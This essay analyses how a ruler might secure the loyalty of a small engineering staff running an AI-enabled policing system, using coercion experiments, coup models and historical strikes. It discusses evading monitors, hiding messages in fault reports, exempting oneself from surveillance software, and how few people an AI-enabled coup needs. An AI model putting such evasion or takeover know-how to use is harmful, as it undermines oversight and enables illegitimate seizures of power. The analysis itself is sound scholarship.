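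Resistance was also more common early on. In the games of random length with messages, subordinates jointly resisted 33% of takings in a group's first three rounds and 16% later. Part of this decline occurs because leaders stop taking money from groups that resist successfully, which leaves the less successful groups in the later figures. But *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, an experiment in which resistance works only if people contribute enough to it, also found less success in later rounds. The risk of joint resistance to an unpopular order may therefore be highest in the first weeks.

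### Knowing who resisted

When a group stays together, the leader can remember who defied him. In the eight-round games where leaders took money in at least six rounds, B resisted in the first round 22 times, and the leader made her the next victim in 18 of those cases. Resisting once alongside A costs B only 2, but if the leader then makes her the victim for the other seven rounds, she gets 2 a round instead of 9 and loses another 49.

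Cason and Mui then ran a version that randomly swapped the subordinates' labels every round, so the leader couldn't tell which of them had resisted. Favoured subordinates resisted 30% of the time instead of 13%, and joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%, even though the subordinates could not exchange messages. Engineers who share one administrator account have similar protection. The ruler can remove that protection by giving each engineer a personal login and recording every command.

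A ruler can also try to learn in advance who will resist. In an earlier experiment with one-round games, Cason and Mui (2006), in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, found that leaders left both subordinates alone 7% of the time when the two could not communicate, and 25% to 37% of the time when they could, depending on whether the subordinates wrote before or after the leader's decision. When leaders could read the messages, subordinates wrote different ones, and leaders used them to choose their victims.

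The leaders in these games could take a few dollars from people but could not jail them. Each game also had only two subordinates, so the results are better evidence about how information affects a group than about how well 20 people could coordinate.

### Monitoring messages

Cason and Mui think their results explain why leaders want to observe their subordinates' communication. They cite a then-new Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names. They also say a ruler has reason to fear even apolitical socializing, because it shows people which acquaintances would act on principle. For example, an engineer may learn more about a colleague by eating lunch together for a year than from any message about politics.

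A small staff may find it easier to conspire, but the ruler can also watch every member closely more easily, a point the security chief left out of his argument. If one security officer can follow the messages of 20 people, the ruler needs 5,000 officers to watch 100,000 police but only ten to watch 200 engineers.

False alarms are more of a problem. Suppose the officers check every engineer once a month and wrongly suspect 1% of the innocent ones. That produces about 24 false alarms a year, and the average engineer is suspected about once every eight years. A ruler could dismiss 24 policemen as a precaution, but he may not be able to replace 24 engineers.

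The engineers also know what the system records, because they run it. They can leave their phones on their desks and talk on a walk. Some could delete the records of their own messages, though a gap might look more suspicious than the messages did. Five people can plot entirely face to face, which is hardly possible for 5,000, so monitoring messages may work least well against the plots that need the fewest people.

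### Paying informers

An informer can report what was said on the walk. To see how much this matters, take an illustrative plot that needs k people, including its founder, who must approach k − 1 colleagues. If each colleague reports the approach with probability r, and everyone who doesn't report it joins, the chance that nobody reports the plot is

(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹

| Chance that a colleague reports (r) | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
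|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 83% | 61% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.0002% | Almost 0% |

At r = 10%, cutting the number of people a plot needs from 50 to five raises its chance of staying secret from 0.6% to 66%. This strongly supports the security chief. But if the ruler can persuade half of his engineers to report what they hear, the five plotters' chance falls to 6%. That is still ten times the chance for 50 plotters at r = 10%, so informers undo most, but not all, of the effect of small numbers.

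Some colleagues will neither join nor report, and each time one declines, the founder must approach someone else. If four in ten join, five quietly decline and one reports, the founder has a 41% chance of recruiting the other four members of a five-person plot before anyone reports it. They must then all keep the secret. If each member has a 2% chance per month of giving it away, a plot of five has a 55% chance of lasting six months, and a plot of 20 has only a 9% chance. But a founder starts with the people she trusts most rather than choosing at random, so the first few approaches are probably the safest.

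The ruler can raise r with rewards, but the money must outweigh an informer's friendship with the others and, on a small staff, her fear of exposure. If five people knew about a plot and the police arrest four of them, everybody can work out who talked. The ruler could protect the informer's identity by arresting her too, but that would make informing less attractive.

He can also send agents who pretend to be recruiting for a plot. Suppose an engineer would never join one. If she keeps quiet about a test, the ruler punishes her and she loses 40. If she reports a genuine plotter, she feels guilt equal to a loss of 10. She does best to report every approach if she thinks more than one in five is a test. Since genuine approaches are rare, a few tests a year could be enough.

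Paying for reports also encourages people to invent them, and a ruler who believes a false one may imprison an engineer he can't replace. Careful plotters will avoid saying anything worth reporting. For example, an engineer can complain about the canteen, then the overtime, and only then the order to fire on a crowd, stopping at any point if her colleague seems uneasy.

Engineers could also write a program, as few policemen could, that encrypts the name of everyone willing to refuse and reveals the names only when k people have signed, where k is the number needed to act. An informer who signed would learn nothing before then. The ruler could respond by having his agents sign. If k is 20 and 15 of the signatories are his agents, the program would reveal the names to him after only five genuine signatories had joined, far too few to stop the system.

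### Separating and rotating the staff

If the ruler splits 200 engineers into 20 teams of ten that never meet each other, a plotter who needs help from another team has to approach a stranger. Suppose a teammate has a 10% chance of reporting the approach and a stranger has a 50% chance. A plotter who approaches four teammates then has a 66% chance of not being reported, but the chance falls to 6% if the plotter has to approach one person from each of four other teams.

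Separating the teams protects the ruler only if no single team can stop the system. Dividing the staff by specialism often creates a team that can, because the whole system may depend on the few people who run the processing centre. To prevent this, the ruler would have to give each essential job to at least two teams, which means hiring more engineers.

Separating the engineers also slows repairs. Suppose a fault involves the cameras, the database and the face-matching software, and three engineers in one room can fix it in an hour. If they work in separate teams, and a security officer takes 12 hours to pass each message between them, a repair that needs two messages takes 25 hours. Twenty such faults a year would put the system out of action for almost 21 days instead of 20 hours. Long delays also make sabotage harder to detect, because an engineer who is deliberately slow looks much like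 one who is waiting for an answer.

Separated teams may be able to act together without talking. An order to fire on a crowd reaches all of them at about the same time, and each may guess that the others are appalled. The teams also have to exchange some technical information, and engineers who write fault reports for one another can probably hide a message in one.

Rotation keeps people from working together long enough to trust one another. The experiments offer some support for this idea. When subordinates could not send messages, they jointly resisted 14% of takings if their group stayed together for all 50 rounds, compared with 7% if groups changed every round. Leaders also took money more often from the changing groups. But subordinates in those groups also met a new leader every round, whereas rotated engineers still answer to the same ruler.

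Rotation also introduces each engineer to more colleagues. On a staff of 200 in teams of ten, an engineer has nine teammates if the teams never change. If the ruler reshuffles them at random every three months, she will have worked with about 34 different colleagues after a year. She knows each of them less well, but she has more chances to meet the few who would refuse an order whatever the others did.

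Each rotation puts someone in charge of equipment she doesn't yet understand, and she is likely to make mistakes until she learns it. Rotation also gives the ruler more people who can do each job, so he can replace any of them more easily and pay less for their loyalty. He can't rotate an administrator whom nobody else can replace, though she may be the one he most wants to move.

### Rival teams

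The ruler could instead hire two teams, each able to run the whole system. The ruler would favour one team and promise a reward to whichever exposes disloyalty in the other. If one refuses to work, the other takes over. At the finance minister's price of $1 million per engineer, a second team of 200 would cost another $200 million a year. The teams might also hide faults from each other, or cause faults and blame their rivals.

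This arrangement resembles the laboratory game, with a team in place of each subordinate. Cason and Mui (2015) ran a version in which every player, including the leader, was a group, in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*. Leaders took money and subordinates resisted at the same rates as in the game between individuals, and communication again helped to deter the leaders. A favoured team may therefore behave much like a favoured person, usually letting the other team suffer, but the ruler has more reason to worry if the two teams can communicate.

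Rivalry could also make each team more dangerous to the ruler. In the experiment by Bornstein and colleagues, groups coordinated better when they competed with another group. A team that has learned to act together to beat its rivals could do the same against the ruler if he stops favouring it. The two team leaders would then need to trust only each other, as long as each could get their own team to follow.

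### Able deputies and loyal ones

The ruler needs deputies to run all these measures, but he may be afraid to choose the most competent ones. Gehlbach writes in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that Egorov and Sonin built the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, the threat to the regime comes from an outsider. A clever vizier, or chief deputy, is useful because he is better at judging which challengers will win, but this also makes him better at knowing when to change sides. A ruler may therefore prefer a mediocre deputy who is less likely to betray him when a challenger is about to win.

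Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the deputy himself may seize power. They find three patterns and name each after a historical figure:

- Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular right-hand man. This is likely when a ruler is too incompetent to trust that he would win a contest for power, or when power is so profitable that any deputy would want to seize it.
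- Stalin chose Molotov, who was able but less brilliant than Trotsky. Rulers generally want a deputy who is neither too incompetent nor too competent.
- Atatürk relied on the very capable İsmet İnönü. A more competent ruler can afford a more competent deputy, provided the right person comes along.

A ruler who knows little about the technology would probably lose a contest with his deputy for control of the system. Amin was in roughly the same position and often served as his own minister of defence, but this ruler can't do without a deputy, because few rulers could be their own database administrator.

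The ruler could choose a mediocre deputy, who would be less likely to overthrow him but also worse at keeping the system running. Suppose an able deputy keeps it running 99% of the time and has a 5% chance each year of overthrowing the ruler, while a mediocre one keeps it running 95% of the time and has a 1% chance. The mediocre deputy reduces the annual risk of a coup by four percentage points but adds about 15 days of downtime a year. If every lost day is equally harmful, the ruler should choose him only if losing power would be worse than a whole year without the system. But a ruler who has dismissed his police might not survive a year without the system, in which case the two deputies are about equally dangerous.

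### Who watches the monitors?

The officers who read the engineers' messages are operators too, and they can turn against the ruler. If each officer can follow 20 people, ten officers can watch the 200 engineers, and one supervisor can watch the ten officers. Watching 100,000 police the same way would take 5,000 officers, 250 people to watch them, 13 to watch those 250, and one at the top. A smaller staff needs fewer layers of watchers, but in both cases the ruler must watch the person at the top himself.

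That person is well placed to start a plot. She can suppress any report about it. The messages that the ruler collects as evidence of disloyalty also let her, or anyone else who can read them, identify unhappy engineers to recruit. If recruiting only those engineers lowers the chance that each reports her from 10% to 1%, a plot of 20 has an 83% chance of staying secret instead of 14%.

Software could do the reading instead, but an engineer would have to install and maintain it, and she could exempt herself and her friends. The ruler could have two people run separate monitoring systems and compare their reports. The two would be working on the same problem, and either could ruin the other by telling the truth. That threat might keep both honest for years, but if they came to trust each other, they could hide a plot from everyone else. The ruler could check their reports against the original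 records only if he knew how to read them.

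## How does the price of loyalty change as an organized group shrinks?

If the ruler's precautions fail, and his engineers find one another and agree to act together, they can demand more pay, which leaves him in power at a higher cost. They can also defect, by refusing to enforce his orders when he most needs them to, or take power themselves.

How much the engineers can demand depends on what they could do if the ruler refused. Suppose a stoppage would cost him $10 million a day and installing a new staff would take 20 days. He would then rather pay any sum up to $200 million than let the engineers walk out. That limit doesn't depend on the number of engineers, so it comes to $1 million each for 200 engineers and $20 million each for ten. If an organized staff can extract the whole amount, the ruler saves nothing by having fewer people to pay.

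The engineers might also ask for something other than money. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that the commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officer corps, and credibly threaten to oust one who doesn't. The dictator then does best to accept institutions that make him share power and consult the officers. Organized engineers could similarly ask for a say in whom the system watches, which the ruler might mind more than a pay rise.

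### The guardianship dilemma

The guardianship dilemma is the old worry that a ruler's protectors can also remove him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The usual conclusion is that the more dangerous a ruler's enemies are, the more he has to fear from his own guards, because he has to arm them more heavily.

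McMahon and Slantchev object that guards who seize power also inherit the ruler's enemies. In their model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever then holds power must face an enemy, either a foreign army or a rebellion at home. If that enemy wins, the general gets nothing.

Suppose ruling the country is worth 100 to the general and his present position is worth 25. A coup costs him 30 whether or not it works, and it works 80% of the time. If his army also has an 80% chance of beating the outside enemy, he can expect 20 from staying loyal and 34 from a coup, so he rebels. If a stronger enemy cuts his army's chance of winning to 50%, he can expect 12.5 from staying loyal and 10 from a coup, so he stays loyal.

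A ruler who faces the weaker enemy can still keep this general. He could make the general's position worth 42.5 instead of 25, or raise the punishment for a coup from 30 to 44, so rewards and punishments can substitute for each other. He could also give the general a smaller army, though it would be less useful against the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always find some combination that prevents a coup.

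It is harder to show from real budgets that money buys loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev discuss work by Jonathan Powell that links higher military spending to fewer coups, but they point out that military budgets combine salaries, which make officers more content, with weapons, which make a coup easier. A ruler can separate the two for engineers by paying them well without giving them access to the drones.

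McMahon and Slantchev argue that coups happen, even if rulers always have the means to prevent them, because guards often know more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a powerful enemy arms his general heavily. If the general knows that the enemy is weak, he turns on the ruler, because he has a strong army and little to fear after a coup. A ruler who underestimates the enemy is safe from his general but can't defend himself against the enemy.

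McMahon and Slantchev support this with research that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, when a ruler and his generals can hardly disagree about the danger. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that an army at the front has fewer opportunities to stage a coup.

The people who run a surveillance system may know even more than a general does. Engineers who can access the message-scanning software can see how many people are planning protests, and they may be able to change what the ruler sees. If they know the opposition is weak while he believes it is strong, he will give them more drones and wider access just when they have least to fear from turning the drones and access against him.

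A very effective system could cause the same problem without any deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government. The public would then be harmless to the ruler, but also to anyone who overthrew him. McMahon and Slantchev warn that if an outside threat suddenly ended, a regime could be in grave danger from the army it had built to meet that threat, and they suggest that some rulers may prefer to keep their enemies.

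### Guards who stand aside

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, thinks a ruler has more to fear from a capable army that does nothing, because it can defect by letting a popular uprising or a rebellion succeed. Capable armies often survive a change of government, so they may have little reason to fight for the old one. The general in McMahon and Slantchev's model fights the outside enemy partly because he would get nothing under its rule. If he expected the new government to keep him on, he might prefer not to fight.

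Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”* formally models guards' choice among fighting for the ruler, fighting for themselves, and standing aside. Guards who stand aside receive whatever the next government leaves them, while guards who fight and lose receive only part of that in either case.

Suppose that ruling is worth 100 to the guards and their present position is worth 45. With their help, the ruler has a 60% chance of surviving an uprising. If they seize power instead, they have a 25% chance of both succeeding and then surviving the uprising. If they fight and lose, they get half what they would have had by standing aside.

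| What the next government would leave them | Stay loyal | Seize power | Stand aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **27** | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 31 | **32.5** | 20 |
| 60 | 39 | 47.5 | **60** |

In the top row, the protesters would imprison or kill everyone connected with the regime, so fear of the public keeps the guards loyal. When the guards' prospects under the protesters are a little better, they prefer to seize power themselves, because failure would no longer be a disaster for them. When those prospects are good, they let the ruler fall. Paine concludes that only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite makes a capable army loyal.

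This affects whom a ruler should hire. Paine finds that if a capable army would do well under the next government, the ruler prefers a weaker army that has no future without him. McMahon and Slantchev think he should hire the ablest general and limit his resources, because an incompetent general would waste them. They traced the 27 men in Saddam Hussein's high command at the end of the Iran–Iraq War. Over the next few years, 11 kept their posts and eight were promoted, although Hussein no longer had to tolerate able generals to fight the war. The sample is small, and the fate of four is unknown. The case also can't settle the disagreement, because Hussein favoured officers from a privileged minority, who may have expected little from any government that replaced him.

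An engineer's prospects under the next government depend largely on what she has done. One who repairs servers might expect to keep working, since the new government will need servers too, while one who chose whom to arrest might expect prison. The ruler could make his engineers more afraid of the public by publishing their names, but his rivals would then know whom to bribe.

Standing aside also works only if other people rise up. If the enforcement system has already stopped people from organizing, engineers who refuse to work may find no crowd ready to overthrow the ruler. They would then have to keep the system down long enough for a crowd to form, or take power themselves.

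### Pay, punishment and the size of the group

McMahon and Slantchev treat the guards as a single general, and Paine treats them as a single military, so neither model shows what happens when the group's size changes. McMahon and Slantchev mention that a coup may be harder to organize in a very large and complex army, which might explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea stayed out of politics. But they set the idea aside because few countries have enough people for such an army.

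The calculation below is original rather than taken from the literature, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that any k of the n operators can try to seize power. They win a prize worth V with probability p and divide it among themselves. If they fail, each loses L, perhaps by going to prison. A plotter also gives up her pay from the ruler whether or not the plot works. Apart from that pay, joining is worth this much to her, if the plotters share equally:

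pV/k − (1 − p)L

The ruler must pay each operator at least this amount to keep her loyal, or nothing if it is negative. Let the prize be worth 1,000, the chance of success be 30% and the punishment be 5, and suppose that a plot always needs half of the staff:

| Operators (n) | Plotters needed (k) | Prize for each plotter | Pay that deters each operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 56.5 | 565 |
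| 20 | 10 | 100 | 26.5 | 530 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 | 8.5 | 425 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a staff of ten, five plotters would win 200 each. A 30% chance of winning 200 is worth 60, and the 70% chance of losing 5 reduces that by only 3.5. On a staff of 200, each plotter would win 10, and a 30% chance of that is worth 3. This is less than the expected loss of 3.5, so the ruler can rely on fear alone. The small staff therefore costs more per person, as the finance minister expected, but it also costs more in total, where the minister expected it to cost less.

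A smaller group divides the prize among fewer people, while each of them still risks the same punishment. To deter plotters without paying them, the ruler would need a punishment of about 4.3 if a plot needs 100 people, 8.6 if it needs 50, and 86 if it needs five. But if he already threatens engineers with death, he can't frighten them much more when their number falls.

In this example, the total bill is 600 − 3.5n until it reaches zero. The 600 does not depend on the size of the staff, because the plotters' expected prize is always 300 and any half of the staff could be the plotters. The 3.5n grows with the staff because more people have something to lose. Without punishment, the bill would be 600 at every size. The selectorate formula for a coalition's price similarly depended on a ratio rather than on the number of people.

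The ruler has to pay all ten operators, even though the rule W = n − k + 1 suggests he needs only six. If he paid 56.5 to six of them and nothing to the other four, the four would need only one more person, and they could outbid him by offering one of the six a slightly larger share of the prize. Paying all ten the same amount leaves no operator who can be recruited cheaply.

The ruler may decide not to pay at all. Without the payments, he faces a 30% chance of losing power, so spending 565 to avoid that risk makes sense only if he values staying in power at more than about 1,880, nearly twice what the prize is worth to the plotters. A ruler who expects to die in a coup may well value his position that highly, but one who could live comfortably in exile may prefer to take the risk.

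### Adding informers

So far the plot has been certain to stay secret. If each colleague whom the founder approaches may report her, we have to multiply the 30% chance of success by the chance that nobody does, which falls with every additional person the plot needs. These are the totals when that chance of a report is 0%, 10% or 50%:

| Operators (n) | Nobody reports | 10% chance per colleague | 50% chance per colleague |
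|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 586 | 525 | 283 |
| 10 | 565 | 354 | 0 |
| 20 | 530 | 144 | 0 |
| 100 | 250 | 0 | 0 |

For a staff of ten, a 10% chance of a report lowers the plot's chance of success from 30% to about 20% and cuts what the ruler must pay by more than a third. If the chance of a report is 50%, the plot has less than a 2% chance of success, so fear of punishment is enough to keep the staff loyal.

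Informers help the ruler far more when his staff is large. If each colleague has a 10% chance of reporting a plot, he can stop paying for loyalty once the staff reaches 30, rather than 172 without informers. On a staff of four, where a plot needs only two people, the same chance of being reported cuts his bill by about a tenth. Informers therefore make a small staff even more expensive relative to a large one, unless the ruler can persuade a much larger proportion of the small staff to inform. The totals exclude what he pays the informers.

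### How many people a takeover needs

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a plot needs half of the staff. If it needs nine-tenths, the ruler pays a staff of ten about 298 instead of 565, and he pays a staff of 100 nothing. If it needs all ten operators, he pays 265. He could give all of it to one operator, because no plot could succeed without her and the others would have to offer her everything they hoped to gain.

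The ruler might get this protection by requiring nine of ten administrators to sign every command. But then any two of them could stop the system by withholding their signatures. He would be safer from a coup and more exposed to a strike, so the money he saved on preventing a takeover might go to meeting demands for higher pay.

A takeover may also need far fewer than half of the staff. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. A tenth of an army could therefore win by occupying the main buildings and announcing that the rest of the army supports it. Even if the other nine-tenths all prefer the old ruler, nobody dares to resist if they don't know this about each other.

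If a plot needs only a tenth of the staff, the ruler must pay 2,965 for ten operators, 2,650 for 100 and 2,300 for 200. The smallest staff still costs the most, but the difference is now modest because few people share the prize even in the larger plots.

Davidson's tactic probably works better in an army than in a control room. A colonel can claim on the radio that distant regiments support him, but an engineer who claims the support of her nine colleagues will find out within seconds if she doesn't have it. In a very small group, plotters may need the consent of most of their colleagues, so the share of the staff they need could rise as the staff shrinks.

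Automation could also reduce the staff without reducing the number of people needed for a takeover. Suppose a plot needs 20 people whatever the size of the staff. The ruler must still pay each operator 11.5, so 40 operators cost him 460, compared with 2,300 for 200. The finance minister is right in this case, but a small staff is expensive when the number of plotters needed falls with the size of the staff.

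A bill of 2,300 is more than twice the value of the prize, so few rulers would pay it for long. A ruler would usually do better to redesign the controls so that seizing power takes more people. If it took 40 people instead of 20, the bill for 200 operators would fall to 800, and if it took 86, to zero.

### Quick replacement

If the ruler can replace his engineers in two days instead of 20, the most he would pay to avoid a stoppage falls from $200 million to $20 million. If there are ten engineers, the most they could get falls from $20 million each to $2 million each.

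Quick replacement does less to protect the ruler from a coup. It helps if the plotters need time, for example because they have to keep the cameras off until a crowd gathers. If having replacements ready cut such a plot's chance of success from 30% to 5%, the bill for a staff of ten would fall from 565 to about 53. But if the plotters can turn the drones on the palace within an hour, new engineers would arrive too late to help.

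The new engineers would also have the same access and opportunity to seize power as the old ones. The ruler would have to pay them as much as their predecessors, or spend more on watching them. To make a takeover less tempting, he has to change what their job allows them to do.

### A prize that does not divide

Some engineers may just want to live under a different government, rather than govern the country or share its treasury. A change of government is a collective good, so they don't have to divide it. Suppose the ruler's fall is worth 20 to each operator, however many take part in the plot. Each operator can then expect to gain 2.5 by joining a plot that can't go ahead without her. The ruler has to pay each of them that much to stay loyal, which comes to 25 for a staff of ten, 250 for 100 and 500 for 200.

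This reverses the earlier pattern, because each plotter's prize no longer shrinks as the plot grows. The ruler now saves money by employing fewer people.

He may save even more because this sort of prize encourages free riding. Suppose an operator sees an even chance that a colleague would take her place if she stayed out. Joining then raises her expected benefit by only 3 and exposes her to an expected punishment of 3.5. She stays loyal without extra pay, and so do her colleagues if they think the same way. Plotters dividing a treasury can prevent this by giving nothing to people who stayed out.

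Real plotters would probably want both a better government and good jobs in it. To predict whether a smaller staff would cost the ruler more, we would need to know which they want more. If they mainly want money and office, their loyalty gets more expensive as the staff shrinks, provided that a takeover needs fewer people too. It gets cheaper if they mainly want the ruler gone.

### What the calculation leaves out

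The chance of success was 30% whether there were five plotters or 100. That may be roughly true if the machines do the fighting and the plotters only need the right passwords, but larger groups can occupy more buildings and persuade more people. If 50 plotters had a 60% chance of winning while five still had 30%, a staff of 100 would cost the ruler 1,000, compared with 565 for a staff of ten.

Plotters also have to hold on to power after they win. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He thinks AI may become able to replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. If it does, a few engineers who seized a fully automated state might be able to keep it, which would also make seizing it more valuable to them.

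The calculation assumes the plotters trust one another to act and to share what they win. If each follower sees an even chance that the leader will keep everything, the price of a follower's loyalty on a staff of ten falls from 56.5 to 26.5. If the plotters can't rely on each other at all, the ruler may be able to keep them loyal for almost nothing with divide-and-conquer offers.

The engineers also have only one opportunity to rebel. If they could seize power in any year, the ruler would have to keep paying them, and a plotter would risk her future salary as well as her freedom. A long, well-paid career would then deter her more than a single bonus equal to one year's pay. The engineers might also wait for a year when the ruler was ill or short of money.

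Finally, the operators in this model are all alike. Suppose instead that on a staff of ten, any plot needs five people, including the administrator who holds the master credentials. The ruler could then pay her 282.5 and the other nine nothing, which is half of what he would pay if any five could seize power. This saving would last only as long as nobody else obtained her credentials.

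## What happened when small technical staffs defied a government?

No ruler has yet faced a strike by the staff of a fully automated police force, but governments have faced strikes by technical staff they could not easily replace. Power-station workers in Northern Ireland helped bring down an administration in 1974. American air traffic controllers lost their jobs in 1981, as did thousands of managers and technicians at Venezuela's state oil company in 2003. In 2023, Israeli air force reservists threatened to stop volunteering for duty. The important questions in each case are how many people took part, how soon the government could replace them, and how much they contributed to the result.

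### Northern Ireland, 1974

In early 1974, unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with Irish nationalists in a new Executive. Many other unionists opposed power-sharing and the Sunningdale Agreement, which would have created a Council of Ireland with the Irish Republic. The Ulster Workers' Council, a small group of loyalist trade unionists, called a general strike for 15 May.

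Most people went to work that morning. According to *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994), the council succeeded only in the power stations, where output had fallen to 60% by lunchtime. Harry Murray, the shipyard shop steward who announced the strike, said afterwards that "the four of us" had been determined to cut electricity and petrol supplies no matter who else went to work.

The Department of Commerce's *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), an official review, puts the electricity load at about 40% of normal by 20 May. It gives no headcount of the power workers, so their share of the staff is unknown. The Irish News' *Ulster Workers' Council strike* reports that the workers shut both of Belfast's power stations and half of Ballylumford, the largest station, while the station in Derry could run only a small gas turbine.

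Under the government's emergency plan, soldiers would do the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs while the technical middle managers carried on as usual. The Army offered to have the soldiers ready in 48 hours instead of the planned seven days. But when the idea became public, middle managers in Belfast and at Ballylumford signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops moved in. Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* lists power-station technicians among the strike's opponents, so the people best placed to defeat it disliked it but still refused to work beside soldiers.

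The heads of the electricity service advised that the Army could not keep the system going even with senior managers directing it. After the strike, the Army estimated that training replacements would take at least two years, about 50 times as long as the strike had lasted, and that even then the replacements might not be good enough.

The strikers also threatened to cut off the remaining electricity. NZPA-Reuter's *Workers back down on Ulster stoppage* reports that the council offered to keep the last working station running if the government did not call in troops. If the council had caused a complete blackout on the first day, it would have had nothing more to threaten.

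The power workers could reduce the electricity supply but not choose who received it. The council had promised enough electricity for homes and farms if industry closed, but the grid could not supply homes without also supplying nearby factories. Oil could be directed, because a tanker driver can pass one filling station and deliver to the next. The council used the drivers, its control of the roads and intimidation to decide who got fuel, and people came to its headquarters to ask for permits. The Department of Commerce thought these requests did much to establish the council's authority and weaken the government's.

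On 27 May, soldiers seized an oil refinery and 21 filling stations. Refinery workers who arrived for the six o'clock shift found the Army there and refused to start. The soldiers and civil servants had trouble with the standby generator, so nobody could pump fuel into the tankers until late afternoon. Only 25 tankers ran instead of the expected 50. Replacing some of the strikers also gave other workers a reason to join them. Workers at the nearby gas plant then stopped production for consumers, and the emergency plan for gas failed because it too relied on technical staff who would not cooperate. The council announced that Ballylumford would close at midnight.

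History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike* adds that Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible, later implied that the seizure was a political gesture, because the strikers could supply more fuel and electricity than the government.

The Executive had already agreed on 22 May to postpone parts of the agreement until 1977 and to shrink the Council of Ireland, but the strike leaders rejected this concession. The British government refused to negotiate with them. On 28 May, with a total blackout approaching, the Executive's unionist members resigned and the Executive collapsed. The strikers called off the strike the next day as support for it fell, and they never got the new elections they had demanded.

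Intimidation and popular support also helped the power workers succeed. *'We couldn't do a Prague'* (Aveyard, 2015) describes widespread intimidation behind the strike. Loyalist paramilitaries blocked roads and frightened people out of factories, and they controlled the approach to Ballylumford, so they could have cut its output without the workers' consent. The strikers' cause was also popular. Unionists opposed to Sunningdale had won 51% of the vote in February. Melaugh considers the alienation of Protestants the most important reason for the strike's success and counts the support of power, gas and petrol workers as another key factor.

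The organizers disagreed about how much they could achieve by cutting electricity. Billy Kelly, who led the power workers, had considered relying only on power cuts. Murray thought oil mattered more, and the paramilitary commander Andy Tyrie did not believe that a power cut alone would bring down the Executive.

### The same power station in 1977

Three years later, another strike failed without the power workers. The United Unionist Action Council, led by Ian Paisley, called a general strike to demand tougher security and a return to majority rule. The Ulster Workers' Council and the largest paramilitary group supported it. Lynn and Melaugh report in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)* that the workers at Ballylumford, which by then supplied about two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity, said beforehand that they would join only if there was clear support across industry.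 They kept working, and the strike ended after 11 days.

The organizers could still intimidate people, and for a time they could disrupt fuel supplies. Police recorded about 1,000 complaints of threats in the first three days. Phoenix, in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*, describes a memo from the second day that put fuel deliveries at about 5% of normal. Roadblocks and a fuel shortage were therefore not enough without the power workers, which suggests that the power workers had made a large difference in 1974.

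Other things had also changed by the second strike. The main unionist party and the Orange Order, a Protestant organization, opposed it, and the government sent 1,200 extra soldiers and took a firmer line. Officials thought the strike failed mainly because it had no single clear aim to unite unionists, and they also noted that people feared losing their jobs. Lynn, in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*, adds that many workers resented the threats, so intimidation may have helped keep Ballylumford open.

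The blocking number had probably changed little, if at all. Government planners warned in 1977 that one or two knowledgeable people could easily cause a temporary power failure by tripping the machines. None did, as far as the record shows. Knowing that an engineer can stop a system is little help in predicting whether she will. The Ballylumford workers were waiting to see what everyone else did.

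The government was also better prepared to replace them. NZPA's *Last-minute bid to halt strike* reports that military experts were ready to run the power stations. Managers would first shut down the whole system, because the power workers had said they would not work with soldiers. Technically experienced troops would then need about 12 hours to deploy and another 24 to learn the equipment. The planners hoped to reach 450 to 550 megawatts, about 60% of normal demand for May. The government never had to use the plan, but it suggests that a ruler who will accept reduced service can replace a staff far sooner than one who wants full service restored.

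### American air traffic controllers, 1981

In 1968, the controllers' union, PATCO, caused long delays just by telling its members to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the regulations required. On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 controllers, roughly three-quarters of the national workforce, walked out. They wanted higher pay, safer conditions and a 32-hour week.

Federal employees had no right to strike. Before the walkout, the government had offered the air traffic controllers a raise, which they rejected by a huge majority. President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return. Most refused, and he dismissed more than 11,000. The union lost its legal recognition, and the government barred the strikers from returning to their old jobs until 1993.

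Training a new controller takes years, but the government didn't need 11,000 replacements immediately. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers took over the towers and radar rooms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, also limited flights at the busiest airports. Airlines were soon flying about three-quarters of their normal schedules.

The FAA expected to restore full staffing within two years, but it took closer to ten. The union counted 481 near misses in the air in the first year after the strike. This is weak evidence that safety declined, because the union had an interest in the result and the count means little without a comparable one from before the strike. By 1987, the new controllers had a union of their own.

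This case shows fairly clearly what a technical staff can do by itself, because pilots and other airline workers kept working. In September, at least 250,000 people joined a trade union march in Washington, but Reagan did not rehire the controllers. The loss of three-quarters of the controllers reduced air traffic by a much smaller share and never threatened the government's survival.

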